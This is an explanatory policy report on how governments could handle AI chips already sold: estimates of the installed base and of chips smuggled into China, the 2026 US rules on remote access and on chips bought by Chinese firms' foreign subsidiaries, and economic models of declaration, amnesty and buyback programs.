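# Grandfathering, declaration and amnesty programs for existing AI chip inventories

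## The chips already sold and the options for dealing with them

An AI chip is a processor designed for the large amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the US company Nvidia, such as the H100; Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design others. A single chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and demand still exceeds supply. Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China and some other countries, and lawmakers and researchers have proposed ways to track where chips go. Such rules usually apply only when somebody makes, sells, exports or transfers a chip. They have little effect on the installed base, meaning all AI chips already sold and still usable when a rule takes effect. Governments have faced the same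 problem with privately owned guns, old power stations, ivory and nuclear material, and the results of their programs to deal with it are the main evidence on what might work for chips.

Export enforcement is the most immediate reason to track where chips are. A chip often passes through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and every handover is a chance to divert it. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (October 2026), that location checks would give investigators leads by flagging chips outside their intended locations. In 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis made a broader case for a chip registry, arguing that it would let the US government see how much computing power key organizations hold and prepare for later rules, such as limits on that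 power.

Old chips matter most for a third purpose, international agreements on AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips with a built-in security processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip has been doing. A state or company could evade an agreement that relies on these processors by stockpiling legal older chips without them and training forbidden models on those chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore also want a registry of the older chips.

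Rules that apply when a chip is made or exported can miss chips already sold. The Chip Security Act, a US bill summarized in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, would require security mechanisms on advanced chips before export, so it would not cover a chip that left the country in 2024. Convergence Analysis considered registering chips at manufacture and requiring reports of later transfers. Under that design, an old chip would be recorded only if it changed hands, so a cloud company that bought GPUs in 2023 and ran them until they failed would never have to report them. Chips already exported are also hard to trace. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, had no reliable way to know where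 chips end up after the first export.

### How many chips there are and who owns them

Nobody has counted the installed base. The fullest public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that bases them on chip companies' revenue and occasional disclosures, analysts' figures and press reports. Because chips differ widely in speed, Epoch AI converts them into H100 equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. For example, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents.

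Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The rest were still being assembled into servers, delivered or installed, a process that Epoch AI assumes takes roughly three to six months. These idle chips are also part of the installed base, but an inspector who visited only working data centers would miss them.

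The total is uncertain. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. The series leaves out smaller manufacturers and everything before 2022, and it does not subtract retired chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its residual group of "Other" owners. According to its *Changelog*, the correction lowered the world total in its ownership data by about 1 million H100 equivalents, or 5%.

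The total is also growing very fast. It roughly tripled in 2025, and the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the stock keeps growing 2.5 times a year, it will reach about 50 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026, and the chips that exist when a rule takes effect will make up 40% of world computing power one year later and 16% after two. Old chips are therefore less of a problem for a regulator who can wait. Their shrinking share is less reassuring if the concern is what a fixed quantity of chips can do, because the existing 20 million H100 equivalents will provide as much computing power as before.

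Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had about a quarter and Meta about a tenth. A declaration rule that bound only these five companies would therefore cover most of the installed base by computing power almost immediately. Individual sites are also very large. Meta's Prometheus data center reached some 760,000 H100 equivalents in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's site-by-site data.

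The remaining 29% includes specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Chinese firms, xAI (now part of SpaceX), and the "Other" group, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes as a significant minority that it cannot break down. Government holdings are hard to estimate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the share of the largest systems held by governments and academia had shrunk, but they may still have more chips than before because the total has grown quickly. Of the AI computing power sold since 2022, 72% has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

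Owners and users are often different companies, which complicates any declaration. OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic probably more than 1 million, but both rent nearly all of them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100 equivalents. Control over the chips' work changed hands but their location and owner did not, so a rule triggered by sales or exports would not cover the change. If both owner and user must declare, the authority has to avoid counting the chips twice, which is much the same mistake Epoch AI made with Oracle's chips.

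### The chips smuggled into China

Less is known about the owners who bought from smugglers than about any others. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, which she equates with one or two leading AI supercomputers. She does not name the source, but the number fits Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). *Diversion and resale* gives a central figure of 466,000 chips (90% interval 211,000 to 1,086,000), or 660,000 H100 equivalents of computing power (290,000 to 1.6 million). The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

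Epoch AI reached its estimate by two methods. The first uses indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. Two cases, those of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nine-tenths of that computing power. Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for errors in the allegations, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. It estimates that 25% of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second method multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000. The first method gives a median of 530,000 H100 equivalents and the second 700,000.

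The agreement between the two calculations is weaker evidence than it appears, because they share some of the same cases and the second borrows much of its design from an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. The true number could also be lower. Courts have yet to test most of the allegations, and in the largest case the indictment describes $2.5 billion of servers going to a front company but explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth reached China. In customs records for 2024 and 2025, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* treats this gap as consistent with large-scale smuggling. The evidence supports "hundreds of thousands of chips" fairly well but doesn't show whether the number is closer to 250,000 or a million.

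### How long chips last and how they change hands

AI chips generally last several years, though Epoch AI notes that the exact figures are disputed. Many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use. Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which suggests that new models are not quickly making old ones worthless. Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020, was still worth smuggling in 2024, and CNAS assumed that A100s made up about a third of the chips smuggled that year.

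The evidence on resale comes mostly from China's gray market, where selling export-controlled chips is legal once they are in the country. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* each found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, and one vendor described typical orders of 200 to 300 chips. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers claimed to have implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and likely unreliable. Resale prices could reach one and a half or two times the manufacturer's price. An owner can therefore sell an undeclared chip on the gray market, and any government offer has to compete with that option.

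### Five options, with or without an amnesty

A government has five basic options for dealing with chips already sold. It can combine these options, for instance by exempting old chips from a technical requirement if their owners declare them.

| Option | What the owner does | What the authority gains | What an amnesty could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption (grandfathering) | Goes on using the chip under the old rules | Nothing, unless the owner has to prove the chip's age | Chips with a doubtful history also qualify if the owner comes forward by a deadline |
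| Required declaration | Reports what it holds and where, or faces a penalty | A register of existing stock | No penalty for late reports or past violations during the period |
| Voluntary registration with incentives | Reports in return for a benefit, such as quicker licensing | A register of those who choose to join | A promise not to prosecute on the basis of the report |
| Retrofit | Adds a required feature to the chip or server | Continuing information or control | Installation without questions about how the owner got the chip |
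| Buyback | Surrenders the chip for payment | The chip itself | Payment without questions about how the owner got the chip |

An amnesty is a limited period in which owners can declare or surrender goods with reduced or no penalty. It helps owners who would incriminate themselves by complying with a declaration rule, and who would otherwise have a reason to stay silent. A cloud company whose invoices show that it bought its chips legally gains nothing from an amnesty.

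A declaration is accurate when the owner signs it but then goes out of date, whereas a retrofit could keep reporting. One candidate feature estimates a chip's location from the time a signal takes to travel between the chip and trusted servers. Feldgoise and his colleagues judged it the most cost-effective of the features they reviewed, but as a retrofit it would depend on what the older hardware can support. A buyback removes the chip altogether. Several of the cases in Epoch AI's data value H100s at about $25,000 each, so buying 466,000 chips at that price would cost about $12 billion, before any premium to match the gray market.

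### Coverage and the unknown total

A program's coverage is the share of existing goods that it reaches. The number reached comes from the program's own files, but the total in existence usually has to come from another source and is often a guess.

If an amnesty brought in reports of 200,000 smuggled chips, it would cover 95% of the total at the low end of Epoch AI's interval (211,000 chips), 43% at the central estimate, and 18% at the high end (1,086,000). At the low end, officials could fairly say that they had nearly finished, while at the high end most smuggled chips would still be unreported. Publishing only the number of reported chips therefore would not show whether the program had worked.

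A chip count is far more informative when it can be compared with an independent total. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but when Nvidia catalogued the company's servers, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Without the import figure, the inventory would not have shown this shortfall of about 50,000. A wider declaration program could check declarations against sales and customs records in the same way, at least for the first buyer.

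A second difficulty is what to count. Coverage can be written as

Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where xᵢ is 1 if the program reached chip i and 0 if it did not, and wᵢ is the weight given to that chip. If every weight is 1, the result is coverage by number. If the weight is the chip's speed, the result is coverage by computing power. An A100 is worth a little under a third of an H100 in Epoch AI's conversion, so a program that registered 1,000 A100s and missed 1,000 H100s would have 50% coverage by number and 24% by power. The difference already affects the smuggling estimates. For 2024 Epoch AI's chip count is 24% above that of CNAS, but its figure for computing power is 54% above, because it assumes a larger share of newer models.

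Older chips' share of total computing power depends on how that power is measured. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares raw 8-bit operations with an index of how well hardware runs AI agents, which also reflects memory and the links between chips. Over a year, raw capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 and the index by a factor of 4.6. Chips in place at the start of that year would therefore make up 38% of the total at the end by raw capacity and 22% by the index.

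The third weighting is by risk, which has no agreed scale, and the weights depend on what the government fears. If it fears that a company will train a dangerous model, chips in the largest clusters should count most, and a declaration by the five big cloud owners would cover much of that risk. Those owners matter much less if the concern is diversion to China. A program could register every chip except the smuggled 3% and report 97% coverage by computing power without reaching any of the chips that export enforcement officials are trying to find.

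## What existing and proposed chip rules say about chips already sold

US export law regulates transactions far more than possession. A company that bought its chips lawfully and keeps using them the same way generally has nothing to report. The law can still apply to an old chip if its owner sells it, rents it to a different customer or learns that an earlier sale was illegal. Rental has become much more important since BIS issued a new rule in November 2026.

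### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies that cannot legally buy Nvidia's best chips have been renting them in data centers outside China. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that appears in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, built a business on such rentals, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). BIS responded with an interim final rule, which took effect on November 19, before the agency had considered public comments.

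The rule's main provision, described in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips to get a license if they know the chips are for a data center that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, and their foreign subsidiaries. BIS reviews applications case by case.

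The rule can apply to chips already sold because it covers transfers. US export regulations define an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within a foreign country, so the chip does not have to move. For example, a Malaysian data center that bought chips in 2024 to serve a Japanese customer would need a license to rent them to a Chinese customer in 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original export. The rule covers some rental agreements that a tracking system based on sales would miss, but only for chips abroad and customers from the listed countries.

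A separate provision requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, explains that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt as long as monthly reports are filed. Those reports will gradually record new shipments, but not chips that were already in the five countries and stay where they are.

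The rule also has a savings clause, which lets transactions already under way finish under the old rules. Qualifying shipments that were en route have 30 days to finish, until about December 19, 2026. The clause does not cover chips already installed.

The table applies these provisions to a Malaysian-owned company that lawfully bought 5,000 H100s in 2024.

| What the company does with its H100s | What the rule requires |
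|---|---|
| Rents none of them to Chinese companies | Nothing |
| Rents 500 to a Chinese company | Nothing, because 500 H100s are below the threshold |
| Was already renting 2,000 to a Chinese company when the rule appeared, and wants to continue | A license within 90 days |
| Starts renting 2,000 to a Chinese company in 2027 | A license for the change of use |
| Rents 2,000 to a Chinese online retailer for product recommendations | Nothing, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems |
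| Sells 2,000 to another Malaysian-owned company | A license for the transfer within Malaysia |

### Converting 12 million TPP into H100s

The threshold for a "significant" volume is more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power used in US chip export rules. BIS introduced TPP in October 2023, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula is

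TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps that the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and the bit length is the size of the numbers it works on. Manufacturers usually count each multiply-and-add step as two operations, so TPP is simply the advertised number of trillions of operations per second times the bit length. Nvidia also advertises a higher speed that depends on skipping zeros, which the TPP formula leaves out.

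An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the conversion is:

1. 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP for one H100
2. 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

An operator can therefore provide at most 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a license. The limit is 2,403 chips for the older A100, at 4,992 TPP, and roughly 333 for Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP.

This threshold is low by industry standards. At $25,000 each, 758 H100s cost about $19 million, and Meta's Prometheus data center has about a thousand times as much computing power. A Chinese company that wants to train a leading model in one place will easily exceed the threshold. However, TPP measures speed rather than total work done, so renting 700 H100s for a year falls below the threshold, while renting 800 for a week exceeds it.

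Splitting chips between sites may also help an operator stay below the limit, which applies to a single data center or to "linked" data centers. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Two unconnected sites with 700 H100s each would both be under the limit, but if linked they would have about 22 million TPP together. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It also identifies the threshold and the method of adding up sites as subjects for industry comments, so both could change.

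The rule can affect only a minority of the world's chips. It applies only when chips are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country, so it does not cover chips that stay in US data centers. According to Epoch AI, only about 18% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China. The rental business that BIS wants to restrict operates in those countries, and much of that 18% presumably serves customers with no connection to China.

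### Ninety days for data centers already serving Chinese companies

A data center that was renting to Chinese companies before the rule appeared has not changed the use or user of its chips, so the change-of-use trigger would not apply to it. BIS added a provision for these operators. If they were already providing more than the threshold amount and want to continue, they must obtain a license within 90 days of the effective date (by February 17, 2027) or "face future export restrictions."

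This partly resembles an amnesty. Operators have a limited time to come forward about an activity that began before the rule, and BIS threatens those who miss the deadline with trouble over future purchases, not fines for past rentals. Applications would also give BIS information it has lacked, such as which foreign data centers serve Chinese companies.

But a license gives the operator much less than an amnesty would. It permits future activity and does not forgive past conduct. BIS can also refuse the license after the operator has disclosed its customers to the US government. The operator must obtain the license within the 90 days, not just apply for it, so even an applicant who files promptly could miss the deadline if BIS is slow.

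The provision has a large gap as a declaration program because it applies only to operators that want to continue serving Chinese customers. A company can end its Chinese contracts before February and never apply. That would achieve BIS's aim of cutting off the Chinese customer, but BIS might never learn how many chips the company had or who rented them next. Even an operator that applies is seeking permission for a service, not submitting an inventory of everything it owns. Owners of smuggled chips inside China have even less reason to come forward, since an application would reveal chips they were not supposed to get.

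The threat of future export restrictions is also stronger for some owners than for others. A cloud company that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips could lose a great deal, so it may disclose the chips it has, while a company that already has all the chips it needs or buys on the gray market could lose little.

BIS also exempts chips used for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show a user, because it considers these systems less of a threat to national security than advanced AI models. But customers can switch the same GPUs between recommending products and training language models. Whether a chip is exempt therefore depends on what the customer runs on it, which a data center operator may have difficulty checking.

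It is also unclear how hard BIS will press operators to apply. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. TechSpot reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and took it as evidence that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule "to the bitter end." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of obstructing action on Megaspeed. If McGuire is right, BIS must process the applications and carry out the threat under a rule it did not want.

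### The dispute over earlier rentals

An operator deciding whether to apply will want to know if its past rentals were legal. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from another law firm, Wiley, argues that they were. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that its export regulations did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this position in 2014. Wiley concludes that, before the new rule, US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in countries where they could not have shipped the chips.

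BIS had already qualified its position in a policy statement of May 13, 2025, which it presented as an update to its earlier opinions. BIS (2025) warned that giving access to advanced chips for training AI models might require authorization, because it could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and the other listed countries. The warning concerned particular dangerous uses and was much narrower than a general ban on renting to Chinese companies.

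In the November rule, BIS calls the new control a "logical extension of existing controls." Chinese-headquartered companies already needed a license to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, so letting them use the same chips over a network would defeat the purpose of that requirement. This is a reasonable argument for the rule, but a weaker argument that the rentals were already illegal, because an extension covers something the earlier controls did not. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable." The 2009 and 2014 opinions give operators a strong defense for ordinary commercial rentals, though that defense is less secure for AI training after May 2025.

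The dispute affects how many operators are likely to come forward. An operator who applies faces little more than paperwork and the risk of refusal if the earlier rentals were legal, but the application could help prove a violation if they were not. A true amnesty would remove this doubt with an explicit promise not to penalize past rentals.

### Chips bought by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries

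Some Chinese companies bought chips abroad through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, rather than renting them. A license requirement for these purchases took effect in November 2023. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, moved the requirement to a different part of the regulations. That May, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, and companies began to ask whether the older requirement had lapsed too.

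In the meantime, Chinese companies may have bought hundreds of thousands of chips through subsidiaries outside China. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) reports this claim but notes that nobody knows how many servers were involved. If the claim is right, the number could be similar to Epoch AI's estimate for all the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

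BIS answered the question on May 31, 2026, in BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The requirement had remained in force throughout. A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance only clarified rules in place since 2023. Beijing criticized the guidance, though lawyers agreed that it was more a clarification than a new restriction, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

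General Prohibition Ten bars anyone from using, storing, disposing of or servicing an item that they know was exported illegally. A data center operator that read the guidance and realized that its chips had needed a license might therefore have had to switch them off. To prevent this, BIS added that, "until further notice," the guidance did not require "bona fide operators" of data centers to stop any of these activities with their chips, as long as they otherwise complied with the regulations.

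This is a weak form of grandfathering. Hogan Lovells, in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), reads it as covering data centers that may have received chips without a valid license. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that BIS did not define "bona fide operators" or give a timeline, so operators do not know whether they qualify or how long they can keep using their chips. BIS gets little from the arrangement because it did not require operators to report their chips in return for permission to use them. Such a requirement would have given it a partial count of the hundreds of thousands of chips that Chinese companies are said to have bought.

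BIS has been stricter about chips made in China. In May 2025, it warned that companies could violate US export controls by using certain advanced Chinese chips. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* (2025) concluded that, to comply, data center companies would have to stop using these chips unless the supplier confirmed that BIS had authorized them or the companies obtained authorization themselves. US law can therefore reach chips that are already installed and running, although BIS chose not to use this power for American chips bought without a license.

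### Voluntary self-disclosure

The same guidance directed companies to Section 764.5 of the export regulations, which permanently allows voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own violation in return for a lighter penalty. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the exemption for data centers a "limited temporary reprieve" and suggests that the reference to self-disclosure may signal closer attention from enforcement officials.

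To get credit, a company must report before BIS or another US agency learns of the violation from someone else. For a serious violation, it sends a short initial notice and then has 180 days to submit a full account with supporting documents. The maximum civil penalty for a large transaction is twice its value. Under guidelines that BIS revised in September 2024, the penalty for a company that discloses starts at no more than half the value of the transaction in an ordinary case and no more than half the maximum penalty in an egregious one. For an illegal sale of servers worth $10 million, the starting penalty would be up to $5 million in an ordinary case and up to $10 million in an egregious one. BIS then adjusts the figure for the circumstances. Under the 2024 revision, BIS also now treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as a reason for a heavier penalty.

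These terms are less generous than those of most amnesties. The company may still pay millions, and BIS can refer the case to the Justice Department for criminal prosecution. Disclosure doesn't make the chips legal either, so the owner has to ask BIS for permission to keep using them. Because the arrangement is permanent, a company faces no deadline, only the possibility that investigators will find the violation first. Epoch AI assumes that about 25% of smuggling is detected, which implies that many violators would think this risk worth taking.

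Self-disclosure is most useful to companies with a compliance department, a business in the United States and a violation that was accidental or marginal. It offers almost nothing to a reseller in Shenzhen who has no US license to protect and is breaking no Chinese law. Any register that BIS compiled from these disclosures would therefore overrepresent the companies it is least worried about.

### The Chip Security Act

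Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before anyone exports, reexports or transfers them to or within a foreign country.

Under the bill, a chip already abroad would need the feature only when someone re-exported or transferred it. If "in-country transfer" means the same in the bill as in the export regulations, a sale between two Malaysian companies would trigger the requirement. The seller would have to retrofit the chip or find a buyer willing to disregard US law. For chips that cannot support the feature, the bill could discourage legal resale and make the gray market more attractive.

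Two other parts of the 2025 text come closer to covering old chips. Companies with an export license would have to tell BIS if they received credible information that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. On a broad reading, this could include chips exported before the law, although many older chips left the United States without needing a license. The text would also allow the Commerce Department to verify the location and ownership of exported chips and to keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. That record could become a register of the chips already outside the United States, but the department would not have to create it. The department could also demand the information only from companies that had received a license or other authorization, which a buyer two or three sales later might never have needed.

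Revised versions of the bill followed in March and June 2026. In any version, how the bill treats old chips depends mainly on whether the duty arises from exporting or transferring a chip or from merely possessing one.

### Duties that come with new licenses or with operation

BIS has also used license conditions to learn more about how chips are used. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, companies that want to sell certain advanced chips to China must show that the recipient will screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. Their total shipments of the product to China and Macau must also be no more than half of what they ship to US customers. BIS can set demanding conditions because the seller wants a license, but it has no such leverage over the owner of a chip sold in 2023, who has no application pending.

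The European Union avoids this problem by tying a reporting duty to the operation of a data center. Since 2024, EU energy efficiency rules have required operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use, water use and server capacity every year. An eight-GPU H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 400 H100s, about half the US threshold for remote access. The duty applies to both old and new data centers, whether or not anyone has bought or sold a chip. It excludes data centers that serve only defense or civil protection, and operators do not have to list their AI chips by model or number. Adding chip models and quantities to the annual report would make it a declaration of most large AI installations in the EU, including chips bought years before.

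## Economic models of owners who may declare, sell or hold on

If officials cannot find undeclared chips, compliance with a law requiring owners to declare their existing chips depends on whether owners think declaring is worthwhile. Economists have studied similar choices by gun owners, taxpayers with hidden income and factory owners with old equipment. Their models are simple enough to apply to a single server.

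### The decision to declare

The standard model of tax evasion is a useful base. As Andreoni (1991), in *The desirability of a permanent tax amnesty*, sets it out, a taxpayer who hides a dollar of income saves the tax t if there is no audit. If there is one, the taxpayer pays the tax and a fine y. With an audit probability of p, the average gain from hiding a dollar is

(1 − p)t − py

With a 30% tax rate and a 10% chance of an audit, hiding income saves money on average unless the fine exceeds $2.70 per hidden dollar.

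A chip owner has more to consider. The owner does better by declaring if

D + R < pF + V

where D is the cost of declaring, including any penalty for past violations that the declaration reveals, and R is the expected cost of later restrictions that only declared chips would face. On the other side, p is the chance that officials find an undeclared chip, F is the penalty if they do, and V is the value of the services and resale income that an undeclared owner loses. The formula assumes that owners care only about average costs. Andreoni's taxpayers also dislike risk, which would make them somewhat readier to declare.

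In an example with illustrative numbers, a company owns an eight-GPU server worth $200,000, which it plans to rent out for four years and then sell. Declaring the server costs $2,000 in staff and legal time. The company sees a 40% chance of restrictions that would cost a declared owner $15,000 a year in lost rentals, so the expected loss is $6,000 a year, or $24,000 over four years. If the company hides the server, it has a 10% chance of paying a $150,000 penalty during that period.

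The government could also arrange for manufacturers to support only registered servers. Suppose warranty and software support are worth $1,500 a year. If resale also requires registration, the company can sell a registered server for $48,000 after four years, but an unregistered one for only $33,000 on the gray market.

| What an undeclared owner risks or loses | Cost of declaring | Cost of hiding | Better choice | Detection chance at which declaring pays |
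|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | $26,000 | $15,000 | Hide | 17.3% |
| Penalty and support | $26,000 | $21,000 | Hide | 13.3% |
| Penalty, support and legal resale | $26,000 | $36,000 | Declare | 3.3% |

If the chance of detection is 10%, a penalty would have to exceed $260,000 to be enough on its own, which is more than the server is worth. Support and legal resale are more reliable incentives because an owner who doesn't declare loses them without any investigation.

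The result for penalties alone depends heavily on the detection rate, which nobody knows well. Epoch AI estimates that authorities detect 10% to 80% of chip smuggling, a range that spans the 17.3% threshold. Reports from third parties could raise the rate. Switzerland now receives reports on its residents' accounts in 97 partner countries, which greatly increases the chance of finding undeclared assets, according to *The Compliance Effects of the Automatic Exchange of Information* (2026). Chip manufacturers' sales records could similarly help authorities find undeclared chips.

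Other owners would respond differently to the same terms. A cloud company that runs its servers until they fail has no resale income to protect, so it would still hide them. A company that bought its server illegally might face a penalty of up to $100,000 under BIS's guidelines for ordinary cases that are self-disclosed, which would raise its cost of declaring to as much as $126,000. An amnesty that waived the penalty and let the company keep the server would bring the cost back to $26,000. A reseller in Shenzhen would still not declare under that amnesty, because its expected penalty might be only $1,500 and its customers do not ask for registration.

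Manufacturers would also have to cooperate, and they have mixed interests in the resale market. *Secondary Markets and Firm Profits* (2021) explains that buyers of a durable good pay partly for the chance to resell it, so closing the resale market lowers the price of new goods. But used goods also compete with new ones. If registration is cheap and quick, most lawful buyers' chips keep their resale value and the manufacturer has less to lose.

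### Waiting for the next amnesty

An amnesty reduces the penalty for declaring today, but it may also lead owners to expect that they can declare later. *The Economics of Tax Amnesties* (Malik and Schwab, 1991) models people who are unsure, when they file their tax returns, how much evasion will bother them. Some later wish they had been more honest, and an amnesty lets them correct their returns. In the model, people therefore report less income initially when an amnesty is more likely. The government has to weigh that lost revenue against what the amnesty brings in.

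The server company would declare if it had only one opportunity, but if the government holds an amnesty every year, the company does better by waiting. Waiting a year avoids $6,000 in expected costs from restrictions, while the company gives up $1,500 in support and bears an expected penalty of $3,750, so it saves $750. It can still get the full resale price by registering just before it sells, and it faces the same choice the next year.

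This gain is small compared with the possible loss. If no further amnesty comes and the company stays hidden, it ends up $10,000 worse off than if it had declared at once. It should wait only if it thinks the chance of another amnesty is above 93%. The company would therefore wait for a predictable annual amnesty, but not for an occasional one.

Andreoni reaches a more favorable view of tax amnesties. In his model, people who knew exactly how their circumstances would develop would never plan to use an amnesty, because they could report the right amount at the start. People use it when bad luck makes them less willing to risk an audit. A permanent amnesty increases cheating, but mostly among people who are likely to come forward later and pay. It also acts as a kind of insurance for people who suffer losses, which Andreoni shows can make the tax system fairer and more efficient.

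His argument is weaker for a chip register. A tax authority can still spend a payment that arrives late, but when a server is registered three years late, most of its working life is already over. The owner has also avoided three years of restrictions, and an amnesty cannot reverse that.

Owners' decisions also depend on the enforcement they expect. *Toward an Understanding of Tax Amnesties* (Gil, Holz and colleagues, 2023) models a taxpayer who decides separately whether to settle debts the government knows about and debts it does not. The taxpayer weighs beliefs about audits, prison and future amnesties, as well as the satisfaction of paying a fair share. In the paper's experiment in the Dominican Republic, a message about prison sentences raised payments of hidden debt by 48%, more than any other message. An amnesty is therefore more promising just before stricter enforcement begins, provided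 owners believe the government will follow through on that enforcement.

### Buyback prices and the goods they attract

A fixed buyback price appeals to owners who value their goods at less than that price. Suppose a government offers $10,000 for any AI chip, and the eligible stock consists of 400 A100s that their owners value at $6,000 each and 600 H100s valued at $25,000 each. The program would collect every A100 and no H100s, which is 40% of the eligible chips but only 17% of their computing power.

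This is an example of adverse selection, the tendency of a voluntary program to attract the goods that matter least. The government could reduce the problem by basing payment on each chip's computing power, since officials can easily identify a chip's model. At $26,000 per H100 equivalent, the owner of an A100 would receive about $8,200, and owners of both models would sell. However, officials cannot easily observe how an owner plans to use a chip. A company that needs its chips for a forbidden project may value them far above the market price and refuse any standard offer.

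Gun buybacks usually offer anonymity because people with illegal weapons, the programs' main targets, are less likely to participate without it (Reuter and Mouzos 2003). A chip buyback could also be anonymous, but a register that names owners would instead have to rely on a promise not to prosecute.

A buyback can also raise demand for new goods, the possibility that Mullin (2001), in *Will gun buyback programs increase the quantity of guns?*, takes up. Owners may hand in old guns that work poorly and spend the money on better ones, and repeated programs may permanently lower the cost of owning a gun, according to the Cato Institute's *Have US Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?*

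The prospect of a buyback can lower the expected cost of owning a new chip. A chip that costs $25,000 and loses 30% of its value each year will be worth about $8,600 after three years, so owning it costs about $16,400. If the buyer sees a 50% chance of a $12,000 buyback at the end, the expected cost falls by about $1,700, or 10%. This happens only if buyers expect a buyback that pays more than the market price. A single unexpected buyback, limited to chips made before a certain date, would give nobody a reason to buy new chips in the hope of selling them to the government.

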